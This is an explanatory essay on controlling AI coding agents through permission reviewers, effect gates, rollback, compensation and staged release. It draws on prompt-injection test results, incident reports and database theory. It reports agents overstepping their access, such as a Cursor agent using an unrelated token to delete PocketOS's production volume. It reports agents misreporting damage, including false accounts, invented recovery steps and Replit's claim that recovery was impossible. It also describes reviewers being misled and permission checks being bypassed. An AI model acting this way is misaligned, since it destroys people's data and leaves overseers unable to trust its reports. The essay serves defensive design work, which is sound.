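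Anthropic commissioned a direct comparison from Trajectory Labs, an outside company, which ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios 10 times each. Anthropic reports that no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. These results are weak evidence about the two reviewers, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Claude models that had no permission checks at all. Most of the difference probably comes from the models doing the work. For Codex, 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access, but full access removes the sandbox as well as the reviewer, so the reduction can't be attributed to Auto-review alone. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

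OpenAI warns that Auto-review never sees what happens inside the sandbox, so catching a harmful script that the agent writes there and the developer later runs outside requires a separate check. Trębacz and colleagues add that a model hiding its intentions could write a harmless-looking request, and that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

If too many routine requests reach the reviewer, OpenAI advises changing the boundary first, for example by letting the agent write to one scratch folder. It discourages broad exceptions such as allowing every Python command. One person at OpenAI had set Codex to always allow `codex exec --yolo`, which starts another Codex with no sandbox or approvals.

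### Which reviewer suits which decision

| Reviewer | Strength | Main weakness | Suitable decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Gives the same answer every time | Can't judge a case that its author didn't foresee | Secret folders, permitted destinations, spending limits |
| Model | Considers context and doesn't tire | Misses some harm, and attackers can mislead it | Frequent requests where a miss does limited damage |
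| Person | Knows what they want and can ask others | Slow, and often approves harm that looks routine | Rare actions with serious consequences, and questions of purpose |

A rule is best when someone can state the limit exactly, as with the SSH key in the build example. Similarly, Anthropic's classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to outsiders, and a user who wants to do so has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. But a model still has to recognise the action, so this "hard deny" is less certain than a blocked network connection.

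The person using the agent may not be the right one to write its rules. A third group in Yan's experiment set a rule in advance for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The options were "allow", "ask" and "never", and participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which put off the decision. This group then blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who were asked to approve each action separately. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran. An administrator with time to think about consequences may write firmer rules. For office workers who use Claude Cowork, Anthropic recommends a boundary that administrators set and users can't waive, because a typical user can't judge a shell command.

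Models are well suited to reviewing the many requests that clear rules don't settle, such as a request to visit an unfamiliar website that may not be relevant to the task. They should make the final decision only where a missed attack can do limited damage. If an attacker can try a hundred times, a model that misses 1% of attacks is poor protection for a customer database on its own.

That leaves people to review actions that are rare and could do serious harm, or that depend on what someone wants. Anthropic found that people caught fewer than one dangerous command in seven, but it still recommends that users review Claude's high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. An engineer who reviews two production changes a week, expects trouble and knows the system is in a better position than a tester at the fiftieth prompt, though nobody has measured how much better. The request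 should also show whether the action is reversible. The practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' study already consider this when they decide.

A team can check whether its reviewers are still reading. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests looking for review times that fall while the approval rate stays constant, and for reviews that take no longer when the work gets more complex. A reviewer who spends four seconds on both a one-line change and a change to 40 files has probably read neither. The paper recommends moving people between tasks and dropping targets that reward volume. It advises against giving the review to someone who benefits from approval, as a developer usually does when their own agent is waiting to finish a job before a deadline.

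## Undoing changes that got through

Reviewers miss things, so an effect gate will sometimes release a change that it should have held. The remedy depends on how far the change has gone. Suppose an agent that maintains an online shop changes the price of a coat from €80 to €8. If the new price is still in staging, someone can discard it before any customer sees it. If it is already on the website, the shop can roll it back by restoring the old price.

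But thirty customers may have ordered the coat in the meantime, and restoring the price doesn't undo their orders. The shop has to compensate, either by delivering the coats at a loss or by cancelling the orders with an apology and a voucher. Compensation doesn't return anyone to the earlier state, and customers whose orders are cancelled still don't have the coat.

### Two older problems with undo

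Computer scientists knew about the limits of rollback long before AI agents existed. Programs that run for days often save checkpoints, which are copies of their internal state, and resume from the latest one after a crash. This restores the program's internal state but can't undo its output. If a cash machine pays out €100 and then crashes, returning to a checkpoint from before the payment erases the machine's record of it, but the customer still has the money.

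This is the output commit problem. The usual solution is to hold each output until the program has saved enough information that it will never have to return to a point before that output. The cash machine would permanently record the withdrawal before releasing the notes.

An agent needs the same precaution. If a harness returns an agent's files and conversation to a point before the agent sent an email, it may send the email again, so the record of sent messages has to stay outside what the harness rolls back. An agent's output also needs a check, because the usual solution is designed for cases where the program was right and only the machine failed. An agent can save its state perfectly and still send the wrong email.

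The second problem comes from databases. To make a transaction take effect as a whole, a database may lock the records involved until it finishes. That is impractical if the work takes hours. In *Sagas* (1987), Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting such work into short transactions T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, each of which takes effect immediately and has a compensating transaction C₁, C₂ and so on. The system then guarantees one of two outcomes. Either all the steps finish, or the system stops after some step j and compensates in reverse order:

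T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

A compensating transaction reverses the agent's change while keeping changes others have made since. Suppose a flight has 40 bookings, an agent adds one, and three other people then book. The compensating transaction subtracts one from the current count of 44, which leaves the correct total of 43. Restoring the old count of 40 instead would wipe out the other three bookings.

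A saga has two weaknesses. Other people can see and act on each step before the sequence finishes, and every step needs a compensation that works.

### Eight ways an effect can go wrong

The catalogue by Trofimov and Novikov covers what happens when these conditions fail. Its eight anomalies fall into three groups:

| Source of the trouble | Anomaly | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown outcome | Duplicated effect | The agent pays an invoice again after losing the confirmation |
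| Unknown outcome | Missing effect | The agent assumes the payment worked and closes the order |
| Unknown outcome | Orphaned compensation | The agent issues a refund for a payment that may never have happened |
| Workflow structure | Uncompensated residue | The trip is off, but the non-refundable ticket remains |
| Workflow structure | Premature effect | An offer letter goes out before the hire has approval |
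| Workflow structure | Contaminated speculation | Invitations name a room that another branch of the work then releases |
| Outside parties | Conflicting effects | Two agents publish incompatible updates based on the same version |
| Outside parties | Phantom compensation | A supplier acts on an offer that the company then withdraws |

The invoice shows why an unknown outcome is so awkward. Once the confirmation is lost, each thing the agent can do next is right in one case and wrong in the other:

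| Agent's next step | If the payment went through | If it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Pay again | Invoice paid twice | Invoice paid once |
| Assume it worked | Correct | Invoice unpaid |
| Cancel the order and issue a refund | Money returned | Refund of a payment nobody made |
| Cancel the order without a refund | Payment for a cancelled order | No harm |

Waiting avoids the choice but leaves the order open. A more capable model would face the same choice, because the missing information is at the payment service. Databases that take part in a shared transaction can run a recovery procedure to resolve this kind of uncertainty, but an outside payment service doesn't run one with the agent.

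When an agent doesn't know whether a payment went through, the service has to offer a way to resolve this. It might recognise a repeated request by its idempotency key, or let the agent look up the payment's status. It could also offer a refund function that first checks whether the payment exists, so the agent can safely request a refund either way.

The non-refundable ticket in the earlier example involves no uncertainty. The agent booked a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time, on a budget of €1,500. It could have avoided the loss by asking for both prices and adding them up before booking. It could also have booked the refundable hotel first. With €800 left, it would have found the flight too expensive and cancelled the hotel without losing any money.

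Putting the irreversible step last works only if there is just one such step. If the hotel is also non-refundable, the second booking can fail after the first has succeeded. Trofimov and Novikov point out that software above the two services can't guarantee that both bookings take effect or neither does. Both services would have to support a provisional booking that the agent can confirm later.

In the supplier example, a company's agent sends an offer, the supplier acts on it, and the company withdraws the offer. Suppose the offer was for 500 custom parts and the supplier has already bought the steel. The withdrawal works as intended, but the supplier still has the steel. The company can pay for it if the two sides agree on a price, but the agent has no command that can reverse the purchase.

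Undo can't reverse what other people do in response to an agent's action. If the agent itself had sent invitations based on a cancelled room reservation, a careful harness could at least trace them and send corrections, but it has no record of the supplier's purchase. Deleting the Meta agent's forum post wouldn't have undone what an employee did after reading it. The only protection is to control when outsiders can first see an effect, as an effect gate does.

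Trofimov and Novikov derived the catalogue by reasoning about what can go wrong, so it doesn't show how often each anomaly occurs. It also leaves out plain mistakes, such as booking a hotel in the wrong city. They compared six research systems and found that none covers all eight anomalies and none controls outside reactions. Ding and colleagues, who coded 435 works for their survey of agents with lasting records, call rollback "the rarest capability".

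### What Git leaves behind

Even when nobody outside has reacted, restoring the agent's own files can fail. Chen and colleagues tested this with five scripted runs in which an agent's step went wrong. Each trial undid the step and then checked whether the task could continue. The 15 trials used no language model, so differences between model runs couldn't affect the results:

| Method | Median time to undo | Median differences left in the files | Task could continue |
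|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.17 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 10.99 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 12.27 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset plus clean | 21.74 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

Git's restore and reset commands bring back earlier versions of the files that Git tracks. They left behind untracked files the failed step had created and traces of its staged effects. Adding Git's clean command, which deletes untracked files, removed these in most of the tasks. It still failed when the step had changed file permissions, because Git doesn't record most of them. The three failed trials are consistent with one scenario failing every time, and the median can be 0 despite these failures.

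Cleaning may also delete new files that the developer hasn't yet added to Git, because Git doesn't distinguish them from the agent's untracked files.

The comparison favours Cordon because it was discarding staged changes, while Git was trying to repair a folder that had already changed. Cordon had done most of the work beforehand by recording what each step changed. Including the failed step and the final check, Cordon took 179 milliseconds, compared with 100 to 111 for Git. The test is therefore good evidence for staging changes, but it doesn't measure how well Cordon could restore files after committing changes.

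In practice, much of the damage is permanent. Zhong and colleagues examined recovery in the 207 of their 290 reports that described confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. Among the reports with a known outcome, 40% involved unrecoverable harm (23% total loss and 17% partial loss, such as work not yet committed to Git). Another 29% involved damage that took substantial effort to repair, for example from backups, and 31% involved damage that was easy to reverse, such as with a single Git command.

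These percentages probably overstate how often agents cause permanent damage, since someone who fixes a problem in a minute has little reason to report it. Still, Git alone isn't enough for recovery, because in 42% of the reports the harm extended outside the project, where the project's Git history has no copies.

### Two deletions and what came back

In February 2026 Alexey Grigorev, who runs an online course platform, was using Claude Code to move another website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and lists them in a state file. Grigorev writes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* on alexeyondata that this file was still on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing resources and began creating duplicates.

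Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. He copied over the old Terraform folder so the agent could compare the two. He didn't notice when the agent replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the course platform. The agent then ran `terraform destroy`. Grigorev let the command run because using Terraform to delete duplicates it had created seemed logical. The command deleted the platform's network, servers and database, which held two and a half years of coursework.

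The same command would have done a harmless clean-up with a different state file. AWS's automatic snapshots disappeared along with the database. Grigorev paid for faster support, and AWS found a snapshot that he couldn't see in his own account. About 24 hours after the deletion, he had the data back, including 1,943,200 rows in one table. Fortune (2026) also reported the deletion and the recovery with AWS's help.

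The second case involved PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. Its founder, Crane, describes it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On 24 April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when a credential didn't match. The agent decided to delete a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, a request to delete the volume, which contained the production database.

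PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but the token also permitted deletions. The volume's backups were stored in the volume itself, so they were deleted with it. PocketOS restored its newest other backup, which was three months old, and spent Saturday helping its customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while people were arriving to collect cars.

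Restoring the old backup reverted the database but not the payment service, which was still billing recent customers whose accounts were missing from the restored data.

Railway later recovered the database, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that the company keeps separate disaster backups at another site and that the deletion had made the customer's backups "look unavailable". It doesn't specify which copy Railway used. Deletions made through the website could already be undone for 48 hours, but those sent by programs took effect immediately. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to both and also delays deleting the backups.

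Crane and Railway disagree about whether a token's permissions could be limited. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to do so. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process made the broadest one the easiest to create.

In both cases, the request that deleted the original also deleted the backups the customer could see. Copies the agent could not reach apparently saved the data, but neither customer had arranged for those copies or knew whether they would work.

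### When rollback is enough

A team can rely on rollback only for changes it can reverse before anyone outside is likely to act on them. Even then, the team needs backups that the agent can't delete, a way to notice damage quickly, practice at restoring, and a clear deadline.

A backup is independent only if none of the agent's credentials can delete or overwrite it. Grigorev now keeps copies that Terraform doesn't manage. He also turned on deletion protection, but notes that a command can turn it off, so an agent with enough permissions could too. Keeping backups in a separate account that the agent can't log in to is safer. In November 2026, Claude deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes while renumbering pages. The files were recovered from Dropbox's version history, which Claude couldn't reach (Cross, 2026, *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*).

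Deletions can be too fast for anyone to interrupt. Cross also describes Claude Code deleting about 48,000 files in 103 seconds. But people usually notice damage soon afterwards. In the cases from Zhong and colleagues' reports where the timing was known, users noticed immediately in 83%, later in 10% and not at all in 8%. Leaks of credentials were typical of the unnoticed cases. A monitoring system can shorten the delay by raising an alarm when the number of records or files drops suddenly, and software teams sometimes let such an alarm trigger a rollback automatically.

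The agent's own report is a poor substitute for monitoring. In 68% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could determine the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had happened. In 11% it gave a false account, sometimes with invented recovery steps. An agent can also say that damage is permanent when it isn't. According to SaaStr, an agent from Replit, a service for building software, deleted SaaStr's database of more than a thousand executives and companies in July 2025 and claimed that recovery was impossible. Replit restored the database from a backup (SFist, 2025), which someone who believed the agent might not have looked for.

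A team should also practise restoring its backups, because a backup can turn out to be unusable. Grigorev admits that he had never fully tested his. Every night, an automated process now creates a new database from the latest backup and counts the rows in one table. This shows that the database opens, but not that its contents are right. Comparing the count with the previous day's would be a better test. Practice also shows how long a restore takes, and a day offline does more harm to a car-rental desk with customers waiting than to a course platform.

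Finally, every form of undo has a time limit. Replit's *Data recovery* describes a plan that lets customers restore a production database to any point in the last seven days. Railway's *Backups* lists daily copies kept for 6 days, weekly copies kept for 27 and monthly copies kept for 89. Suppose a Railway customer uses all three schedules, and an agent corrupts some records but nobody notices for ten days. By then every daily copy contains the damage. The newest clean weekly copy could have been up to 7 days old when the damage happened, so restoring it would lose between 10 and 17 days of work. The customer can count on having a clean weekly copy for only 20 days after the damage, and a clean monthly copy for 59.

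Shorter limits can expire before anyone is back at work. With Railway's 48-hour delay, a deletion at 5 p.m. on Friday becomes permanent at 5 p.m. on Sunday. A team with nobody on call at weekends would need to review such deletions before they happen.

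## What software deployment shows about approvals, staged release and rollback

Software companies have released changes and rolled them back for decades, and their experience is the closest thing to a long trial of effect gates. Engineers run what they like on their own machines, and nobody approves a `cargo build`. The controls apply later, when a change reaches users. At a large company, these controls have to work mostly without people. In the foreword to DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), Gene Kim recalls that Amazon was making 136,000 deployments a day in 2015, more than one a second. DORA is a research group at Google Cloud that has surveyed software teams for over a decade.

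### From merge to full release

Merging a change usually doesn't put it in front of users. At companies that release in stages, it goes through several more steps:

1. Build: a server turns the merged code into the package that will run.
2. Canary: the new version goes to a small share of machines or users. The name comes from the birds that miners carried to detect gas.
3. Health checks: software compares error rates, response times and similar measurements with those of the old version.
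4. Gradual expansion: the share grows in steps, with checks at each one.
5. Automatic rollback: if a check fails, the previous version comes back without anyone having to decide.

The package that users receive from a build can contain code that was not in the source reviewers read. In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool that most Linux systems include. The published release archives contained a build script that was not in the Git repository. The script assembled the backdoor from what looked like test files, so someone who reviewed only the repository would have missed the step that activated it.

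Google's *Canarying Releases* calls the machines that still run the old version the control, as in an experiment. Engineers compare the machines running the new version with the control because errors also rise for reasons unrelated to the change, such as heavy evening traffic, which affect both groups.

Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between many websites and their visitors, releases new software first to its own employees, then to free users, and then to growing percentages of all customers. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), each team has to define beforehand which measurements count as failure, how fast to expand and what happens if a step fails. Some companies combine these measurements into a single score. Google Cloud's *Introducing Kayenta* presents a tool that runs statistical tests on the measurements, combines the results into a score, and uses it to continue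 the release, stop it or refer the decision to a person.

A canary release lets a small part of an effect past its commit point to find out what happens, so it isn't quite an effect gate. If the new program has a fault, it affects users in the first 1%. Rollback restores the old program, but anything the new one did to those users in the meantime needs compensation.

### What canaries and risk scores catch

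New Relic's *Canary deploys best practices* describes a balance between how long a canary runs, how large it is and which measurements it uses. A small canary can miss a rare fault. Suppose a service handles a million requests an hour, 1 in 1,000 fails for ordinary reasons, and a new version breaks a further 1 in 10,000. A 1% canary receives 10,000 requests in an hour. About 10 of them would fail anyway, give or take 3, and the fault adds one more, which is too small an increase to distinguish from normal variation. At full release, the same fault breaks 100 requests an hour. If the new version instead breaks 1 request in 100, the canary has about 110 failures in its first hour instead of 10, and an automated check can stop the release within minutes.

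Few published measurements exist of how much harm canaries prevent. Chamley, a solutions architect at Google Cloud, reports that the navigation app Waze estimates canaries can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, but the estimate is old and comes from the company itself. Dauginis and Chen report in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* that over 80% of releases at CloudKitchens go through a canary, and over 95% of those for critical services, but these figures don't measure how many faults the canaries catch.

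Li and colleagues (2020) give firmer numbers in *Gandalf*, which describes the system that monitors releases in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Many releases run at once, so before stopping one, the system has to identify which most likely caused a new fault. For software on the machines that run customers' programs, it caught every bad release with a serious impact, and 92.4% of the releases it stopped were bad. For the services that manage the cloud, it caught 99.8%, and 94.9% of the releases it stopped were bad. A release counts as bad in these figures only if somebody eventually traced a problem to it, so they leave out faults nobody noticed.

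Risk scoring tries to pick out dangerous changes before release. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024), Abreu and colleagues describe a model at Meta that learned from past changes that had caused severe incidents. They calculated how many such incidents Meta would have caught by holding back the changes with the highest scores:

| Share of changes held back | Incidents caught at random | Incidents caught by the model |
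|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 18.7% |
| 10% | 10% | 27.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 84.6% |

Language models trained for the task did better than this simple statistical model. Still, holding back the riskiest 10% of changes would have let through those behind 72% of the incidents. Review might not have prevented all of the other 28%, since a reviewer might have approved the held changes anyway. A risk score is useful for deciding which changes scarce reviewers should check, but a low score is a poor reason to skip the later stages. To build a similar score for its agents, a team would need a history of harmful agent effects to train on, and few teams have one.

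### What approval boards achieved

Many organisations also require approval from outside the team, often from a change advisory board, a committee that meets to accept or reject proposed changes. Like someone answering an agent's permission prompts, the board judges a description of work it didn't do.

DORA surveys people in software teams about how their organisation approves changes and how well their releases go. The main measurements are the time from Git commit to release, how often teams release, how long they take to recover from a failed release, and the change fail rate, which is the share of releases that need immediate repair. The researchers then look for patterns across thousands of answers.

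*Accelerate*, a book by Forsgren, Humble and Kim, covers the results up to 2018. According to its main passage, as quoted by Kosli, a company that sells software for automating change control, teams that needed outside approval delivered changes more slowly, released less often and took longer to recover from failures, while their change fail rate was neither better nor worse. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* summarises the 2019 survey, which likewise found no evidence that formal outside review was associated with fewer failures. The survey did find support for the idea that slow approval does harm indirectly, by leading teams to save up changes and release them in larger batches, which fail more often.

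*The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (sysdesign-wiki, 2023) recounts a review by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority of about a million changes at financial firms. Boards had approved over 90% of major changes, and some firms had not rejected a single change in 2019. As with the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts, most of the changes may have been sound. Even so, a board that rejects nothing all year does little to filter changes, though it can still improve proposals because people prepare for its meetings.

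The DORA findings are correlations, since nobody has assigned approval boards to companies at random, and they could hide a real benefit. Organisations with old, fragile systems have the most reason to set up a board. Suppose fragile systems would fail on 20% of changes without a board and 15% with one, while sturdier systems fail on 15% without one. A survey would find the same failure rate with and without boards, even though the boards prevented some failures. The answers also come from the people doing the work, and someone annoyed by a board may judge everything around it more harshly.

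A separate survey, Forrester's *The New Change Management*, found no correlation between sending every change to a board and either availability or failure rates. Effective change management in general, however, had one of the study's strongest correlations with good availability. So the problem seems to be requiring outsiders to approve every change. DORA similarly recommends review by colleagues while the work is under way, automated tests and monitoring, and extra scrutiny for changes that analysis flags as high-risk. It also advises against adding another layer of approval in response to an incident.

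For agents, this evidence supports sending a reviewer few requests and choosing a reviewer who knows the work. It gives much weaker support for dropping approval of rare effects that can't be undone. A release that exposed a customer list without anyone noticing, but otherwise ran well, would still count as a success in the change fail rate.

### Faster code and less stable releases

More recent DORA surveys cover what happens when AI writes much of the code. In 2024, each 25% increase in an organisation's use of AI went with a 1.5% fall in throughput (how much a team releases and how quickly) and a 7.2% fall in stability, according to TechTarget's *Google DORA*. A year later, greater use of AI went with higher throughput but still with lower stability.

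DORA's 2025 survey ran from 13 June to 21 July and received nearly 5,000 responses. DORA scored each person's AI adoption from three questions about how much they relied on AI, how much they trusted its output and how often they turned to it to solve a problem. It estimated that, of two people with the same traits, environment and processes, the one with the higher score would report higher throughput and better code, but also more instability.

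Instability here combines the change fail rate with the rework rate, which is the share of releases that are unplanned and made because something broke. According to RedMonk (2025), DORA added the rework rate in 2024 because the change fail rate didn't fit well with its other measurements. In 2025 DORA began reporting effects relative to the spread of answers, so the two years' effects can be compared in direction but not in size.

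Lopopolo argues that corrections take little effort when agents write the code. If AI lets a team repair faults quickly, instability should do less damage in teams that use AI heavily. DORA looked for this effect and found none. Instability was still associated with worse products and more burnout. The survey covers only mid-2025, when few teams worked the way Lopopolo's does, so it doesn't refute his argument, but it puts the burden of evidence on teams that want to rely on fast repair.

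DORA published another report in 2026, on the financial return from AI. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), a post on a personal blog, takes three figures from it: incidents per pull request up 242%, monthly incidents up nearly 60%, and a change fail rate that rises from 5% to 6% in the report's model. Faros, a company that sells engineering analytics, gives almost exactly the same 242% from its own data on 22,000 developers, so both figures probably come from the same measurement. The first two increases are also inconsistent if they are simple totals, because the number of pull requests would have to have fallen by more than half, but Faros reports that more were merged. The figures may come from different groups of teams or be averages of each team's ratio. It is more believable that incidents rose than that they rose by these amounts.

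CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026), also from a vendor, similarly reports that AI-driven changes break more often and take longer to fix. The main contrary evidence comes from the company that He and colleagues studied, where the share of reverts fell slightly as volume tripled.

Teams can be both fast and stable. CircleCI found a small minority that increased volume and stayed stable. In DORA's 2025 survey, the two groups of teams that were both fast and stable made up nearly 40% of respondents. Spotify's merged changes more than doubled with AI, and InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) describes how the company reworked its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity to keep up. DORA lists working in small batches among the practices that help teams benefit from AI. Small batches are easier to check and roll back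 than large ones, but they mean more releases, which is a reason to let automated checks handle most of them.

### Changes that went around the stages

Some of the worst outages of recent years happened at companies whose staged release process worked well, but the changes that caused the outages did not go through that process.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate, including many at airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike released new versions of its program in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version behind. But this update was a data file describing new attack patterns, and CrowdStrike sent such files to every machine at once. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but affected machines crashed each time they started, so many couldn't download the correction and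 people had to repair them by hand. The company has since released these files in stages too.

Cloudflare had a similar gap sixteen months later, as its account of the 18 November outage shows (Cloudflare, 2025). Its software uses a file of traits to recognise bots. A database query generated a new version of the file every few minutes, and Cloudflare sent each version to every machine in its network. The file normally listed about 60 traits, and the software had room for 200. After a team changed a database permission, the query began to return duplicates, the file outgrew the limit, and the program that handles customers' traffic crashed.

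Cloudflare was introducing the permission change gradually, which made the fault harder to find. Only the updated part of the database produced bad files, so the network failed, recovered and failed again, and engineers at first suspected an attack. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, about three hours after the first customers saw errors. Although the team staged the database change, it did not stage the release of the file that caused the outage.

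Another outage followed on 5 December, during a staged release. Cloudflare was raising the limit on how much of each web request it inspects, to protect customers from a newly discovered vulnerability. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the new limit, so engineers turned the tool off, following the standard procedure for a switch designed to make things safer. They used the configuration system, which reaches every server within seconds. This exposed an error that had been in the code for years (Cloudflare, 2025), and sites behind 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic failed for about 25 minutes.

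Losing 28% of traffic for 25 minutes is equivalent to losing the whole network's traffic for seven minutes. Automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident after three minutes. If the change had reached only 1% of servers and been rolled back automatically after the same three minutes, the loss would have been equivalent to about half a second of the whole network's traffic. An alert might take longer to fire when so few servers are affected, but even a much slower one would have kept the loss far below seven minutes.

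Google had a comparable outage in June 2025. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cloudflare’s latest outage proves dangers of global configuration changes (again)* quotes Google's finding that a change to its quota settings had been "replicated globally within seconds". According to Google's incident report, the faulty code had already passed a region-by-region rollout two weeks before. That rollout missed the fault because a canary tests only what the software does while the canary runs, and triggering the faulty code required a setting that didn't exist yet.

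Cloudflare stopped other changes to its network and began a programme of reforms. It completed them by May 2026, according to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026). A new system, Snapstone, now releases configuration changes in stages, with health checks, by default, according to sysdesign-wiki's summary, *Code Orange* (2026).

The reforms also covered what happens when a staged release doesn't catch a fault. During the outages, Cloudflare's access controls had kept staff from the tools they needed. In November many customers couldn't log in to change their settings, because the login page depended on a service that was down. People need a way to roll back a change that doesn't depend on the system the change broke. Programs that receive a damaged file now have to fall back on the last good version or let traffic through unchecked. That suits a company whose customers mainly want their sites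 to stay up. A check meant to prevent leaks should instead hold everything when it fails, which is why an agent's harness shouldn't run commands outside the sandbox if the sandbox can't start.

Fixing one weakness can introduce another. Cloudflare (2026) reports that its reforms caused an outage on 20 February 2026. Staff had been manually removing customers' address ranges from its service on request, which was risky, and the automation being introduced to replace that process failed.

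A gate that is only a written procedure is even easier to bypass. In April 2022, Swedbank changed one of its central IT systems without following its own change process. Its regulator found that "none of the bank's control mechanisms were able to capture the deviation".

A gate checks only the changes that pass through it, so anyone building one for an agent should look hardest for a fast route around it that people consider harmless. At CrowdStrike and Cloudflare, that route carried data and settings. For an agent, the equivalents include its memory file, instruction files and network allowlist, which are short pieces of text that change what later runs do. The Pragmatic Engineer argues that staging every configuration change isn't worth the work for smaller companies, because it slows development and nobody sees the benefits when it succeeds. A small team still has time to list the channels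 that bypass its gate.

### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

Deployment gates find faults that change a measurement. When Cloudflare's program crashed, error rates jumped within minutes. But if an agent copies a password into a public comment, every request still succeeds and the canary shows a healthy release. A canary also misses a backdoor that does nothing until its author uses it. An attacker who knows about the canary can make the program behave well until the canary ends, as with Caper's trial runs.

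Staged release also works less well with little traffic. In the online shop example, thirty customers ordered the mispriced coat. If the shop had shown the new price to only 1% of its visitors, it could have expected 0.3 orders in the same time. About three times out of four, there would have been no orders, and the wrong price would have passed the trial. Cloudflare has enough traffic to learn something from 1% of it within minutes, but most people who run an agent don't.

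Many of an agent's effects also can't go out to 1% first:

| Effect | Smaller first release | What might stop the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Software update | 1% of machines | Crashes and errors |
| Newsletter to 40,000 customers | 400 customers | Complaints, undelivered messages |
| New price in a large shop | 1% of visitors | Unusual orders |
| Deleting a database | None, though the service can hide it for a few days before erasing it | Programs that fail without it |
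| One refund | None | Little, since few customers report being overpaid |
| Sending out a secret | None, because the first copy is enough | Nothing |

A newsletter can be released in stages, like software, because it is one change repeated many times. Most of what an agent does is more varied. It answers a complaint, edits a contract and pays an invoice, and there is no second, similar invoice to serve as a control, so a good result with one action is little evidence about the next. Effects of this kind need to be held entirely until they pass review, or limited in how much damage each can do.

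Part of the good record of staged release may also be due to the engineers who write the changes. An engineer who can run commands freely still has colleagues, a reputation and a job to lose, and seldom follows instructions hidden in a web page. Agents differ from engineers in these ways, so the same release process might be less safe with them.

Staged release does work well for changes to the agent itself, such as a new model, new instructions or a wider permission. These affect every later session, so there are many similar cases to compare. A company that wants its support agent to issue refunds without approval could allow this for a random 1% of tickets and keep requiring approval for the rest. After a few weeks it could compare money refunded, corrections by staff and repeat complaints in the two groups, then widen or withdraw the permission. Someone would also have to read a sample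 of the refunds to find mistakes that these figures don't show.

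## A worked design for one coding agent, and how to test it

Suppose a software company wants an agent to fix bugs in one private repository. The agent reads bug reports in the company's issue tracker, writes and tests a fix, and posts status updates for whoever reported the bug. Customers can file reports, so some of the text the agent reads may come from an attacker.

For each bug, the company starts a new virtual machine with a clone of the repository, and deletes the machine afterwards. The machine contains no passwords or tokens. Separate programs outside it push branches, post comments and contact the model, and only they hold the credentials for doing so. An inventory of the channels might lead to these settings:

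| Channel | What happens to it | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Commands and files inside the machine | No person approves them; a model screens the commands | Delete the machine |
| The fix | Staged on a branch; tests and a model check it, then a person merges it | Revert it, and repair whatever it did while live |
| Dependencies, test workflows, agent instructions | Staged for a person, at the top of the diff | Revert them, and recheck anything that ran with them |
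| Automated tests | A rule starts those that need no secrets; the rest wait for a person | Delete the test machine; replace any exposed credential |
| Package downloads | A rule allows them from an internal copy that accepts no uploads | Delete the machine |
| Pages on listed documentation sites | A model checks the full address for private text | Impossible; replace any leaked credential |
| All other web addresses | Blocked | As above, if the block fails |
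| Issue tracker | A rule allows reading, for this project only | Nothing to undo |
| Requests to the model's provider | A rule allows them, with the company's own account | Impossible; replace any leaked credential |
| Routine status updates | A rule releases fixed texts, on the assigned issue only, up to three per bug | Post a correction |
| Comments in the agent's own words | Staged in an outbox; a model checks them, then a person releases them | Post a correction |
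| Memory file | Staged as a new version for a person | Restore the old version and recheck later fixes |
| Logs | A rule removes known kinds of secret, then stores them out of the agent's reach | Replace any exposed credential |
| Main branch, other repositories, production systems | Blocked | Restore from backups the agent can't reach, if the block fails |

The developer who owns the code receives one bundle per bug, containing the diff, any free-text comment and any change to the memory file. Seeing these together lets the developer check that the comment describes the fix. The developer must also be able to reject one item and accept the others. Otherwise the bundle would have the same fault as the `cargo build` prompt, which allowed only one answer for several effects.

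### Minutes per decision

Assume that each day the agent runs 400 commands, makes 30 requests that cross the machine's boundary, and fixes four bugs. Thirty requests is realistic for at least one company, since 7.2% of actions left the sandbox in the snapshot of OpenAI's own use that Trębacz and colleagues published. That rate would be 29 in 400.

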